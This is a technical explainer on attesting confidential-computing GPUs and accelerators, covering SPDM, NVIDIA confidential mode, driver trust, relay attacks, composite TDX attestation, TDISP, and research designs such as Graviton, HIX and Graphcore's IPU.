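In this design, the server's management controller sends SPDM requests to the accelerator over the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), which carries messages between components inside a server. The controller discovers the device, agrees on algorithms with it, requests its certificates, sends a challenge, and then asks for signed measurements. The messages can travel over I2C or I3C, simple connections separate from the main link between the GPU and the host. Discovery typically finishes before the operating system starts,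 and the controller can repeat the attestation at any time.

The document requires accelerators to measure their firmware afresh for every request rather than return stored measurements. It is a draft, version 0.5, and is not evidence that any product complies. MCTP also does not guarantee that a message has bypassed the driver. For example, the H100's kernel driver uses MCTP to send start-up instructions to the chip's security processor.

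### Which products support it

The clearest evidence is for NVIDIA's networking products. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists SPDM over MCTP for the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network adapters, BlueField-3, the NVLink6 switch chip and NVIDIA's external root of trust. The edition updated in December (NVIDIA, 2025) listed only ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3, so support has expanded quickly. The absence of GPUs from the list is weak evidence that they lack the feature, because the document covers only networking products.

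NVIDIA describes the procedure in detail for the switch tray of its GB200 system, which connects many GPUs. External roots of trust on the tray report SHA-384 hashes of the management controller's software, the switch firmware, the tray processor's start-up firmware, and a programmable chip's configuration. Each also measures its own firmware. A remote verifier logs in to the management controller through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, and sends a nonce. The controller collects the signed measurements, and the verifier downloads them.

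Less is publicly documented for GPUs. An answer in the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?* described Hopper as effectively the only NVIDIA GPU generation with SPDM attestation, after a proof of concept in the earlier Ampere generation. Intel's service now also supports Blackwell, but its client collects the reports from the GPU driver. The NVIDIA engineer's account of the external root of trust shows that some GPU boards provide an out-of-band report about their flash memory, but not that an H100 will send its full report of 64 records that way.

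AMD's Alveo MA35D, a video accelerator card, answers SPDM requests over MCTP, according to Xilinx's *SPDM Attestation*. A controller on the card provides the measurements. The card does not support the commands for fetching a certificate or issuing a challenge, which Blocker and colleagues require. A verifier would therefore need another source for the card's public key.

Management controllers also need software that supports SPDM. HPE's iLO 6 controller software has used SPDM to authenticate add-in cards since version 1.10. Sun has proposed adding a background program to OpenBMC, a widely used open-source alternative, to carry SPDM messages between the controller and devices.

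### Why the management controller is also untrusted

A management controller has extensive power over a server and can be easier to attack than the operating system. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities in a common controller firmware package, along with nine working exploits. The company's security researchers worked from a copy of the firmware, without its source code. The vendor, American Megatrends, supplies firmware to many server makers and has since issued patches.

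Several of the flaws were elementary. The login code compared usernames one character at a time and stopped at the first difference, so the response time showed how many characters were correct. With a username, the researchers could use a flaw known since 2013 to obtain a hash of its password and guess the password offline. Another flaw let an attacker run code during a login attempt without a valid password. Standard defences such as randomised memory addresses would have made this harder, but the firmware lacked them.

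From the controller, the researchers changed the host's start-up settings, opened a command shell without a password, wrote to the host's flash memory and disabled Secure Boot. An attacker with this access could replace the GPU driver and so might control both routes to the verifier. Two matching reports would then not be independent confirmation, although their signatures would still be valid.

Controllers on accelerators can have flaws too. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* warns that an attacker with sufficient privileges could crash services on the management controller of AMD's MI300X by sending malformed Redfish commands. Such a crash could prevent a verifier from getting an answer over the out-of-band path.

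A compromised controller still cannot forge a report, because only the components that produce reports can use the signing keys. It can withhold or relay reports, as a driver can, and it may be able to replay them if the verifier is careless. On the GB200 switch tray, one of the commands for requesting measurements lets the user omit the nonce, in which case the management controller generates one. A compromised controller could then choose an old nonce and return the old report that contains it.

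The out-of-band path is most useful against an intruder who controls only the driver. If the driver drops a request, the verifier can still reach any hardware that responds to the management controller. The path is less useful against an owner who wants to deceive an inspector, because the owner controls both routes without needing an exploit.

### Weak points in the verifier

A correct report is of little use if the wrong person controls the verifier. Gu and colleagues describe a verifier that runs inside the tenant's confidential virtual machine. This can work for a tenant who installed the software, but an inspector could not rely on it, because the company under inspection could change the verifier to approve anything.

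A remote service avoids this problem but concentrates trust in its operator. NVIDIA issues the GPU's certificates, publishes the reference values, runs the revocation service and operates the remote verifier. Intel's Trust Authority normally forwards the report to NVIDIA, checks the signature on NVIDIA's result, and includes that result in its own, so it does not independently verify the GPU.

Intel also offers a local verifier, which makes the comparisons without sending the report to NVIDIA's attestation service. It still needs reference files and revocation status from NVIDIA, so a data centre without an internet connection cannot complete the check in this form. Intel says it is still improving the local verifier's error handling. If a verifier treated an unavailable revocation service as a pass, an attacker could hide a revocation by blocking the connection. When Trust Authority relies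 on NVIDIA's remote service and cannot reach it, Trust Authority returns an error and issues no result. Long delays can also make the nonce expire, so Intel recommends that client software retry.

Outdated reference values can make a genuine GPU fail attestation. Some Hopper GPUs have a repair feature that permanently disables faulty memory channels by setting fuses, which changes the GPU's measurements. NVIDIA warned in an advisory that driver releases before 550.127.05 do not recognise the change, so a repaired GPU can fail with a measurement mismatch. An operator who sees many such failures may start to ignore mismatches, including those caused by an attack.

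The verifier's result is a signed file whose signature remains valid after the check, so someone could keep a good result and present it again after loading different firmware. The relying party can detect this by comparing the nonce in the result with the one it sent. If a verifier stores revocation answers to save time, those answers cannot contain a new nonce, so the verifier must accept the risk that NVIDIA has revoked the certificate since it received the answer.

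## Linking the chip's report to the driver and machine that use it

NVIDIA's "driver" reference values cover only the firmware files that the driver loads onto the GPU, usually from `/lib/firmware/nvidia/`. In the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer who had assumed the values were hashes of NVIDIA's kernel modules loaded a modified kernel driver and still passed GPU attestation. According to the reply, NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

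In confidential mode, the GPU cannot check the kernel driver by hashing it, because the driver runs in the private memory of a confidential virtual machine (VM), which the GPU cannot read.

On Hopper, the forum test shows that a passing "driver" check does not cover the kernel module. Cloud documentation can obscure this. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes GPU attestation as "verifying the GPU driver, the GPU device, or both", so a customer could easily conclude that the check covers the module.

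### The driver holds the session keys

Data moving between a VM and a GPU crosses PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in cards. The host's administrators can intercept this traffic, so NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts it. At start-up the kernel driver opens an SPDM session with the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU, and the two agree on a master secret. All the session keys derive from that secret. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of them on an H100:

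| Part of the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) |
| SEC2, the security processor | 6 | Channels for submitting work (4), a channel for erasing freed memory (2) |
| Copy engines, which move bulk data | 32 | Data such as model weights: 8 engines, 2 directions, 2 privilege levels |

The kernel driver has all 44. CUDA, which runs without special privileges, obtains its 18 keys from the kernel driver.

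When the hospital's application sends patient records to the GPU, the records start in the VM's private memory. CUDA encrypts them with a copy engine's key and puts the result in a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in ordinary memory that both the VM and the GPU can reach. The copy engine fetches the encrypted records, checks them for tampering, and decrypts them into a protected region of the GPU's memory. Gu and colleagues inferred part of this route because CUDA is closed software, but they observed CUDA requesting the keys.

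An administrator outside the VM can read the staging buffer, but it contains only encrypted records. A malicious driver inside the VM can copy the records from private memory before CUDA encrypts them. It can also pass the master secret to the administrator, who can then decrypt any traffic they have recorded. This leak would be hard to notice because the secret is only a few dozen bytes long. The GPU's report would remain valid throughout the attack because the chip, its firmware and its security settings would all be correct.

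An honest driver also leaves some information exposed. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the GSP encrypt the contents of their commands but not the surrounding queue data. An administrator could use this data to follow the GPU's activity, and might be able to change it to reorder, repeat or omit commands. Transfers of 4,096 bytes also took noticeably longer than transfers of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing could reveal something about a transfer's size. None of this exposed the records themselves. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the queue data too.

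### Does the GPU withhold its keys until attestation succeeds?

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a GPU that releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has passed verification. If so, a GPU that failed attestation could not receive any data. But Gu and colleagues found that on the H100, the driver and the GSP negotiate the master secret during start-up, before the GPU's resource manager begins to run, and the verifier asks for a report later.

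Release notes from NVIDIA (2025) describe a different safeguard. In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until a "GPU-Ready" bit is enabled. NVIDIA's attestation software can enable it after a successful check, but a user can also do so by hand. The bit keeps an honest user from accidentally starting work too early. It offers little protection against a malicious driver, which could ignore the bit or copy data that never reaches the GPU. The hospital should therefore withhold its records until its own verifier has approved the machine, rather than rely on the driver to refuse them.

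### Measuring the driver with the host's processor

The host's processor can help measure the driver because it controls the VM's memory. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for confidential VMs, the processor signs a measurement of what the host loaded into the VM, along with data that the VM supplies. The signing key is rooted in the processor's silicon.

Intel's equivalent is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a TDX report. One field contains the measurement of the VM's initial contents. Four registers hold measurements that software can extend while the VM runs, and another field has room for 64 bytes of the VM's own data.

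The initial contents may not include the driver, which normally sits on the VM's disk. The developer in the forum suggested two Linux features that could extend the check to it. One is dm-verity, which compares each block of a disk with a tree of hashes and refuses to read a block that does not match. The other is the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which can hash files as the operating system loads them. With dm-verity, the process could work like this:

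1. The host loads the VM's start-up code, and the processor measures it.
2. The start-up code measures the operating system kernel and its settings, which include the top hash of the disk's tree.
3. The kernel loads the GPU driver from the disk. If somebody has changed the driver file, its blocks no longer match the tree, and the kernel cannot read them.
4. The VM requests a signed report from the processor and includes the hospital's nonce.
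5. The hospital compares the measurements with the values it expects for its own disk image.

An attacker could change the driver and rebuild the whole tree, but this would change the top hash and therefore the measurement in step 2. The hospital has to calculate its own reference values, because NVIDIA publishes values for the GPU's firmware but not for the hospital's disk image. It must recalculate them whenever it installs a new driver.

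This remedy verifies the driver's integrity, but the driver must still be trustworthy. The driver still holds the keys and can read the records, so it remains part of the trusted computing base for keeping the records confidential. An original NVIDIA driver with an exploitable bug, such as the two that Quarkslab found, will pass all five steps.

A correct disk image can also have unsafe settings. If the VM lets an administrator load unsigned modules after start-up, someone could load a modified driver from another location without changing the disk. IMA could record this, but only if the hospital has configured it to measure kernel modules and checks the record. Kostal and colleagues' format includes fields that show whether the VM enforces code signing and whether kernel debugging was on at start-up. Another shows whether TDX is in debug mode, which lets the host read the VM's private memory.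 A relying party should reject a VM in that mode even if every hash is correct.

### Joining the two reports

Composite attestation combines the processor's report with the GPU's. In Intel's Trust Authority, client software sends both reports. Intel itself checks the processor's TDX report and adds NVIDIA's result for the GPU. Intel prefers this to checking the GPU alone because the GPU depends on the confidential VM to manage the data it receives.

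The relying party still needs to read the details. Kostal and colleagues' sample result gives "affirming", the highest rating, both overall and for the TDX component. But it also marks the processor's security version as out of date, cites two Intel security advisories, and lists GPU measurements, including those of the fuses, for which the verifier found no reference values. The sample only illustrates the format, so it is not evidence of how a real service would rate such a machine, but it does suggest that the hospital should set its own rules for outdated security versions and unmatched measurements.

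Putting two results in one file also does not prove that they came from the same machine. In Intel's description of the system, the GPU can be local or remote, as long as its driver runs on the same server as the GPU. A remote GPU can be legitimate, but the hospital needs to know which GPU will receive its records.

### Why a nonce is not enough

Suppose the hospital's VM runs an unaltered driver on machine A, which a dishonest administrator controls. He also has access to machine B, which contains a genuine H100.

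1. The hospital sends nonce 48213 to the VM on machine A.
2. The VM requests a GPU report with this nonce. The administrator has attached a device that imitates an H100.
3. The device forwards the nonce to machine B, where the genuine H100 signs a report and returns it.
4. The VM sends the hospital that report along with a report from machine A's processor.
5. Both reports contain the right nonce and have valid signatures, so the hospital releases its records, and the VM sends them to the imitation device.

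The nonce shows that a genuine GPU signed a new report, but not that this GPU is attached to the VM. A relay attack can therefore succeed if nothing links the encrypted session to the GPU's report. The driver can prevent this by making the device prove, when it sets up the session, that it is the GPU that signed the report.

According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's GPU reports do not identify the VM that uses the GPU, and the TEE.fail attack exploited this by using a report from another GPU.

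Replacing the hospital's nonce with a hash of the nonce and the VM's public key would not solve the problem, even though the GPU would then sign a value specific to this VM. The GPU signs whatever nonce it receives, so the imitation device could forward the hash as easily as the original nonce. The GPU has to sign something about the session it is taking part in.

### Signing the session

In SPDM's certificate-based key exchange, the device signs a hash of the messages that set up the session. These messages include the public numbers the two sides use to calculate their shared secret.

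In a toy version with small numbers, each party picks a secret number s and sends the other the remainder of 5^s after division by 23. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number and again keeps the remainder after division by 23.

| | Driver | Imitation device | Genuine GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret number | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Public number | 8 | 10 | 19 |

If the driver and the GPU exchange 8 and 19 directly, both arrive at the shared secret 2. The imitation device can instead withhold these numbers and send 10 to each side. It then shares the secret 6 with the driver and the secret 5 with the GPU. The device can decrypt everything the driver sends and still obtain a GPU report with the correct nonce.

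Now suppose the GPU also signs the two public numbers in its session. It received 10 and sent 19, so it signs the pair (10, 19). The driver sent 8 and received 10, so it checks for a signature on (8, 10). The signature does not match, so the driver ends the session. The device cannot produce a signature on (8, 10) because it lacks the GPU's private key.

The device could avoid detection by forwarding 8 and 19 unchanged, but without knowing 6 or 15 it could not calculate the shared secret. It would only carry encrypted messages between the driver and the GPU. This is acceptable for the hospital, whose records would reach a genuine GPU in encrypted form. It would not satisfy an inspector who wants to know which building the GPU is in, because a signed transcript does not show how far away the GPU is.

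This defence works only if the driver checks that the key that signed the session belongs to a genuine GPU and that the same GPU produced the attestation report. Gu and colleagues describe the key negotiation and the later report as separate steps. Kostal and colleagues' format has an optional field for the public key that verified the GPU's report, which software in the VM could use to check whether that GPU is the one in its session. The hospital cannot see the session, so it has to rely on that software to make the comparison and also needs the processor's measurement of the software.

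### Putting the GPU into the processor's report

The VM can link the reports for a remote verifier by using the field in the processor's report that holds the VM's own data. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this on machines with untrusted owners. The system first obtains NVIDIA's attestation report, then embeds it and information about the machine in the user-data field of the TDX report.

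The field holds only 64 bytes, while the H100's report has 64 measurement records. Even at 32 bytes each, the hashes alone would take up 2,048 bytes. In practice, the VM has to put a hash of the GPU report in the field and send the full report separately. A more complete version could use this value:

D = H(nonce, GPU report, session transcript, VM public key)

With SHA-512 as the hash function H, D is exactly 64 bytes long. The hospital receives the separate items, recalculates D, and compares it with the value the processor signed. The values differ if someone between the VM and the hospital has substituted another GPU report. If the values match, the hospital can encrypt its records with the public key so that only this VM can read them.

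But the processor signs any 64 bytes that the VM provides, without checking what they mean. Malicious software in the VM could include a borrowed GPU report in D and get a valid signature on D. The hospital must therefore check the VM's measurement before relying on D.

The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware* also requires all later attestation requests from a VM to come from the same internet address. This is meant to make it harder for the owner to copy the encrypted disk and start it on another machine. But the address doesn't identify the machine, so an owner who controls the original connection could forward the copy's traffic through it.

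An inspector could add some protection by recording which GPUs are in which machines. The TDX evidence in Kostal and colleagues' format includes an identifier for the physical platform, and NVIDIA's results include one for the GPU, so the inspector could check the pair against the record and detect a report from a GPU that belongs in another machine. This check would not detect the move if the company physically moved a GPU but relayed its messages back to the original machine.

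### Device assignment in hardware

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential VM, which is a type of isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). TDISP works with SPDM, which authenticates the device, and with Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts PCIe traffic. Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV-TIO build on these standards.

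On the processor's side, a component called the TEE Security Manager applies the security rules. Its counterpart on the GPU is the Device Security Manager. Gu and colleagues describe the general procedure:

1. The host assigns the GPU to a VM and starts attestation over SPDM.
2. The processor's security manager checks the GPU's identity and measurements and passes the evidence to the VM.
3. The VM decides whether to accept the GPU.
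4. If it does, the GPU may read and write the VM's private memory directly. The IOMMU, the hardware unit that filters devices' access to memory, blocks devices that the VM has not accepted.
5. IDE protects the PCIe traffic, and a marker on each trusted message, called the T-bit, separates it from ordinary traffic.

TDISP also requires the device to lock its configuration before the VM accepts the device. If the host changes a locked setting, the device enters an error state and the VM has to establish trust again.

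This gives a stronger link than a file containing two reports, because the device that passed the check is the one that gains access to the VM's memory. An imitation device could not complete the authenticated session that protects the connection. TDISP also removes the need for staging buffers. Gu and colleagues expect this to make developers less likely to leave data unencrypted by mistake, since they would no longer have to choose which data objects to protect.

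With TDISP, the driver would have less encryption to do, but it would still run inside the VM and handle the records before the GPU received them. TDISP therefore protects against administrators outside the VM but not against a malicious driver inside it, so the hospital would still need the processor's measurement of the driver.

| Method | What it links | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
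| Same nonce in both reports | Both reports to one request | The GPU report may come from another machine |
| Signed session transcript | The encrypted session to a particular GPU | A malicious driver may give away the keys |
| GPU details in the processor's report | The GPU report to a particular VM | Unchecked software in the VM may use a borrowed report |
| TDISP with IDE | A GPU to the VM's private memory | A malicious driver may copy data inside the VM |

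### What Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin support

Public documentation does not show complete TDISP support on any of these three generations. NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell describes both bounce buffers and direct access with TDISP and IDE. But according to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, cited by Gu and colleagues, both generations supported only encrypted transfers through bounce buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, and its developers planned further work for later versions.

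*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, from August 2026, describes the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU as encrypted. This description fits a system with or without TDISP, because data encrypted before it enters a staging buffer stays encrypted on the link. Kostal and colleagues' format could remove the ambiguity with a field for the purpose of a GPU report, which takes values such as "CC-Bounce-Buffer" and "CC-TDISP". The relying party can also use this field to reject a report that the GPU produced for a different purpose, such as an infrastructure check over an out-of-band path.

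| Generation | One GPU | Several GPUs in one VM | Connections between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Supported, with staging buffers | Eight GPUs and four switches | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell | Supported, with staging buffers as of driver 590 | Eight GPUs reported working with driver 590 | Encrypted in hardware |
| Rubin | Announced as future support in May 2026 | No public confirmation found | No public confirmation found |

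There is little evidence about Rubin. Red Hat (2026), a software company that supports confidential computing on NVIDIA GPUs, wrote in May that the technology worked on Hopper and Blackwell "today, and Rubin in the future". NVIDIA lists SPDM attestation for its NVLink6 switch chip, but that listing does not show what a Rubin GPU can report or how it joins a confidential VM.

### Jobs across many GPUs and switches

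Large AI models often need more memory than one GPU has, so they are split across several GPUs that must exchange data. NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs is called NVLink, and chips called NVSwitches route the traffic. Each additional chip gives an attacker another place to read or change the data.

On Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe for these jobs. According to NVIDIA's 2025 release notes, the host must assign all eight GPUs and all four switches to a single VM. The mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for performance reasons, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, according to NVIDIA's announcement. NVIDIA also says there that attestation measures the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs.

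A verifier therefore has to check 12 device reports in addition to the processor's. The switch reports can reveal a switch with the wrong firmware, but not a physical tap on the connection between a switch and a GPU. The relay problem also applies to every device. If a malicious administrator substituted another switch's report for just one switch's own, that switch could read unencrypted data even though the other 11 reports were accurate.

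Blackwell adds encryption hardware to NVLink to protect the previously unencrypted connections. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, this hardware runs at close to the connection's full speed. In August 2025 NVIDIA's software still limited a confidential VM on Blackwell to one GPU. A user in the same thread later reported working systems with eight B200 GPUs, driver 590 and full NVLink encryption. This report is evidence that the feature runs, but not an independent test of its security. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* also describes the NVLink connections in a multi-GPU system as encrypted.

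The draft format for composite attestation does not yet fit these systems well. Kostal and colleagues assume that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, because each GPU should keep the relying party's secrets in its own isolated environment. A model split across eight GPUs breaks this assumption. They also assume that the set of devices stays fixed after setup, and require the system to block any new GPU until attestation is repeated.

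The draft's format does include an optional field that states whether all the components are "provably bound to each other", with a value of "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft doesn't specify how to establish the answer, so "true" is only as reliable as the verifier's method. The draft also has no formal standing as an internet standard. A relying party that needs a link between the devices should treat a missing field or "unknown" as a failure.

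Jobs on more than one machine need further checks. A job on 1,000 GPUs, with eight in each VM, would involve 125 VMs and 125 composite results. These results do not protect the network between the machines, so before two VMs exchange data, each should verify the other's result and use the public key in it to set up an encrypted connection. NVIDIA's 2025 release notes list GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network adapters access GPU memory directly, as incompatible with confidential mode. Data for another machine must therefore pass through the VM, so the hospital must again trust the driver and the rest of the VM's software.

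## Accelerator designs that do not trust the host driver

With a confidential VM, the hospital can check which GPU driver is running, but that driver still holds the session keys and handles the records. To leave the driver out of the trusted computing base, designers have to move this sensitive work elsewhere. Researchers have tried moving it to the GPU, to a protected program on the host's processor, and to a compiler that finishes before the job reaches the host.

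### What the hardware has to take over

The accelerator must keep its keys from the driver, but on an H100 the driver holds all of them. A safer chip would agree on keys directly with software the hospital trusts, and the driver would only carry the messages.

The accelerator must also check its commands. Encryption protects data in transit, but a driver that chooses the chip's instructions could run a different program on the data after decryption. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) states that GuardNN, a research accelerator with encrypted inputs and outputs, does not guarantee correct results, because an attacker who controls the host's processor can tamper with the accelerator's instruction schedule.

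The accelerator must control its own memory mapping. GPU programs use virtual addresses, which page tables translate into physical locations in the GPU's memory. The driver normally writes these tables, so a hostile driver could wait until the GPU has decrypted a hospital's records, then map the same physical memory into its own program and read them.

A protected program on the host or a computer at the hospital also has to hold the other copy of the keys and encrypt the data. In either case the host can still refuse to run the job, and denial of service is out of scope for all the designs below.

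### Graviton: a GPU that checks its driver's requests

*Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) proposes changes to a GPU's command processor, which receives commands from the host and passes them to the compute and copy engines. The GPU's cores and memory controller stay the same.

The design trusts the GPU, its firmware and the memory inside its package, but not the driver, the operating system or the connection between the GPU and the host. The hospital's application and a modified CUDA library run in an enclave, a part of a program that Intel's SGX isolates from the operating system. They could also run on a computer at the hospital.

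A session starts like this:

1. The GPU has a permanent endorsement key in its fuses. At each start it generates a new attestation key and signs it with the endorsement key. A certificate authority checks that signature and issues a certificate.
2. The library asks for a secure context, which is a set of GPU memory and command queues reserved for one user, and supplies a public key.
3. The command processor generates a secret channel key and encrypts it with that public key. It then signs a report with the encrypted channel key, a hash of the public key, the firmware version, and flags for debugging and preemption.
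4. The driver carries the report to the library, which checks the certificate, the signature and the hash. If all are correct, the library decrypts the channel key.

If the driver replaced the library's public key with its own in step 2, it could decrypt the channel key, but the hash in the report would expose the substitution. After step 4, the library encrypts and authenticates each command with the channel key and a counter. The counter lets the command processor detect whether the driver has dropped, repeated or reordered commands.

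Graviton's attestation key does not depend on the firmware, unlike a key derived with DICE. Altered firmware that could use the key might therefore report a false version number. Graviton's guarantees rely on the firmware being sound, so the design would also need a mechanism such as secure boot.

### Who owns a page of memory

Graviton divides the GPU's memory into three regions. The host can read and write the unprotected region. The GPU's engines can use the protected region, but the host cannot access it directly. Only the command processor can use the hidden region, where it keeps the channel keys and a table of page owners. The table needs 64 bits for each 4-kilobyte page, or 12 megabytes for a GPU with 6 gigabytes of memory.

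The driver still decides where to put data, because it has to share the memory among programs. But it must ask the command processor to change the page tables. Suppose the hospital's records are on a protected page:

| What a hostile driver tries | How Graviton responds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Map the page into another user's program | The command processor compares hashes of the two users' public keys | Refused |
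| Release the page and then map it elsewhere | The command processor requires an authorisation code made with the channel key | Refused |
| Read the page directly from the host | The PCIe controller blocks access to the protected region | Refused |
| Put the hospital's next buffer in unprotected memory | The command processor reports how many pages are protected, with a code that the driver cannot forge | The library detects it |
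| Destroy the whole context | The command processor clears the pages before anyone can reuse them | The job stops, but the records stay secret |

The command processor has to accept the last request without the hospital's authorisation. Otherwise a program that crashed would occupy its memory indefinitely.

To send records, the library first loads a small decryption program into protected memory. It has the command processor measure that memory and compares the result with its own hash of the program. It then encrypts the records in the enclave, uses the GPU to copy them, and starts the decryption program with an encrypted command that includes the data key. The program checks the records for tampering before it decrypts them.

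Graviton would also prevent the debugger attack that Zhu and colleagues described against PixelVault, because in Graviton the enclave contains the library that controls debugging. The signed report shows whether debugging is on.

### Graviton's overhead

Volos and colleagues estimated the performance overhead at 17% to 33%. They had no GPU with the new commands, so they emulated the command processor in software on the host, using an NVIDIA GTX Titan Black and open-source drivers. They did not put the CUDA library in an SGX enclave.

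| Benchmark | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Image classifier on Cifar-10, a set of 60,000 small images | 17%, with an assumed hardware decryption engine |
| BlackScholes, which calculates option prices | 26% |
| Autoencoder on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits | 33% |

The Cifar-10 program ran 73% slower during initialisation, 57% slower in testing and 53% slower in training without the assumed engine. It starts many short GPU programs, and the emulator needed 3 microseconds to decrypt each start command. Volos and colleagues estimated that dedicated hardware would take about 30 nanoseconds, and calculated the 17% from that estimate.

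Copying data securely also took longer, at 177 milliseconds for 64 megabytes instead of 11. Decryption on the GPU accounted for 88 milliseconds of this, and hashing on the host's processor for 52. A chip with its own encryption hardware could avoid much of this work.

The emulation probably overestimates some of the overhead, because every look-up in the ownership table had to cross the PCIe connection. It is a weak test of security, because the host ran the checks that are supposed to restrict the host. The argument that Graviton is secure depends on the design of the commands, which no chip in the experiment implemented.

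### HIX: moving the driver into an enclave

Graviton needs a new GPU. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proposes HIX, which leaves the GPU unchanged and instead modifies the host's processor and PCIe controller.

HIX takes the critical parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system and puts them in an enclave. The rest of the driver stays outside and does routine work such as assigning virtual addresses. Setting up the system involves these steps:

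1. The driver enclave registers as the GPU's only owner. The processor records this in memory that no software can access.
2. The PCIe controller freezes the settings that route messages to the GPU and discards any later attempt to change them.
3. The driver enclave registers the addresses through which it will control the GPU. Whenever the processor looks up a translation for one of these addresses, it checks that the request comes from that enclave and that the translation matches the registered one.
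4. The driver enclave reads the GPU's start-up firmware, checks it, and resets the GPU to remove any code that the operating system may have left there.
5. The hospital's application runs in another enclave. The two enclaves attest to each other and agree on a secret key with the GPU.

The hospital's application encrypts its records once and puts them in ordinary shared memory. The driver enclave has the GPU copy the encrypted records and then starts a decryption program on it. This avoids decrypting and re-encrypting the records on the way to the GPU.

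HIX protects the hospital from the operating system's driver by replacing it with an attested one. The hospital must still trust the new driver, which has the secret key and sends all the GPU's commands. A bug in it could expose the records, as could a bug in a measured driver in a confidential VM.

The GPU in HIX also has no attestation key. HIX relies on the PCIe controller to report that the slot holds a physical device rather than a software imitation, and on the driver enclave to check the firmware it reads. A custom-built card that returned a copy of genuine firmware might pass both checks. Jang and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the card and the PCIe connection. That is reasonable against a remote intruder, but an inspector could not accept it because the owner chooses the cards.

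In HIX, if the operating system kills the driver enclave, the processor still records the dead enclave as the GPU's owner, so no other program can use the GPU until someone switches the machine off and on. This protects the ownership record, but it also lets a hostile operating system put the GPU out of service by killing the enclave.

### Why HIX's overhead varies so much

Jang and colleagues emulated the new processor features in a virtual machine connected to a real NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580, a card with 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Two matrix operations show what determines the cost:

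| Operation on matrices of 11,264 × 11,264 | Without HIX | With HIX |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 2.1 seconds | 4.9 seconds |
| Multiplication | 44.9 seconds | 47.8 seconds |

Matrix addition and multiplication transfer the same amount of data. Each moves two matrices in and one out, or 3n² numbers for matrices of size n × n. Addition needs only n² calculations, while ordinary multiplication needs about 2n³. At this size, multiplication does about 7,500 calculations for every number transferred, while addition does one for every three numbers. HIX encrypts the transfers but does not change the calculations, so it adds only a small fraction to the running time of multiplication.

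Across nine programs from Rodinia, a standard set of GPU benchmarks, HIX's average slowdown was 26.8% and its largest was 154%. The average understates the overhead of protection because several short programs ran faster with HIX. The prototype started tasks more quickly than the software it was compared with, for reasons unrelated to protection.

In *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor*, Wu, Tian and Kim proposed using enclaves on unmodified hardware. They objected that existing designs either need modified processors or GPUs, which keeps current systems from adopting them, or rely on untrusted software such as the driver.

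### Graphcore's IPU: a root of trust on the board

Microsoft and Graphcore, a British chip company, built their design in silicon. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes experimental extensions to Graphcore's GC200 Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). The IPU has 1,472 tiles, each with a processor core and private memory. Together the tiles hold about 900 megabytes.

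The extensions add three main components:

- The Confidential Compute Unit (CCU) is the root of trust. In the prototype it is a separate microcontroller on the same board as the IPU.
- Trusted mode locks the host out of the IPU's configuration and tile memory. The only way to leave this mode is to reset the chip, which erases that memory.
- Encryption engines between the tiles and the PCIe connection decrypt incoming data and encrypt outgoing data at the connection's full speed.

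The CCU generates its own device secret the first time it starts and never reveals it, so neither Graphcore nor the board's owner can calculate the chip's keys elsewhere. It then uses the secret to derive a stable identity key and other keys that change with the firmware.

In the prototype, the second piece of firmware can use the stable identity key, so a malicious copy could certify a key for a different firmware version and pass itself off as that version. Graphcore's signature check should keep such firmware from running. Vaswani and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement, in which only the permanent first piece of firmware can use the identity key, but they did not build it.

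### A job from compilation to decryption

Suppose the hospital wants to train a model on its records, using an IPU in somebody else's data centre. The 2022 paper gives the steps for a mode that needs no trusted software on the host:

1. The hospital compiles the whole training job on its own computer. The compiler produces a program for each tile and a manifest, which lists the program's hash, the points at which the IPU must synchronise with the host, and the keys it will need at each point.
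2. The hospital encrypts the program and the records and uploads them. The keys stay behind.
3. The host's software asks the CCU to prepare the IPU. The CCU waits for outstanding transfers to finish, switches the IPU to trusted mode, erases the tiles' memory and measures the configuration.
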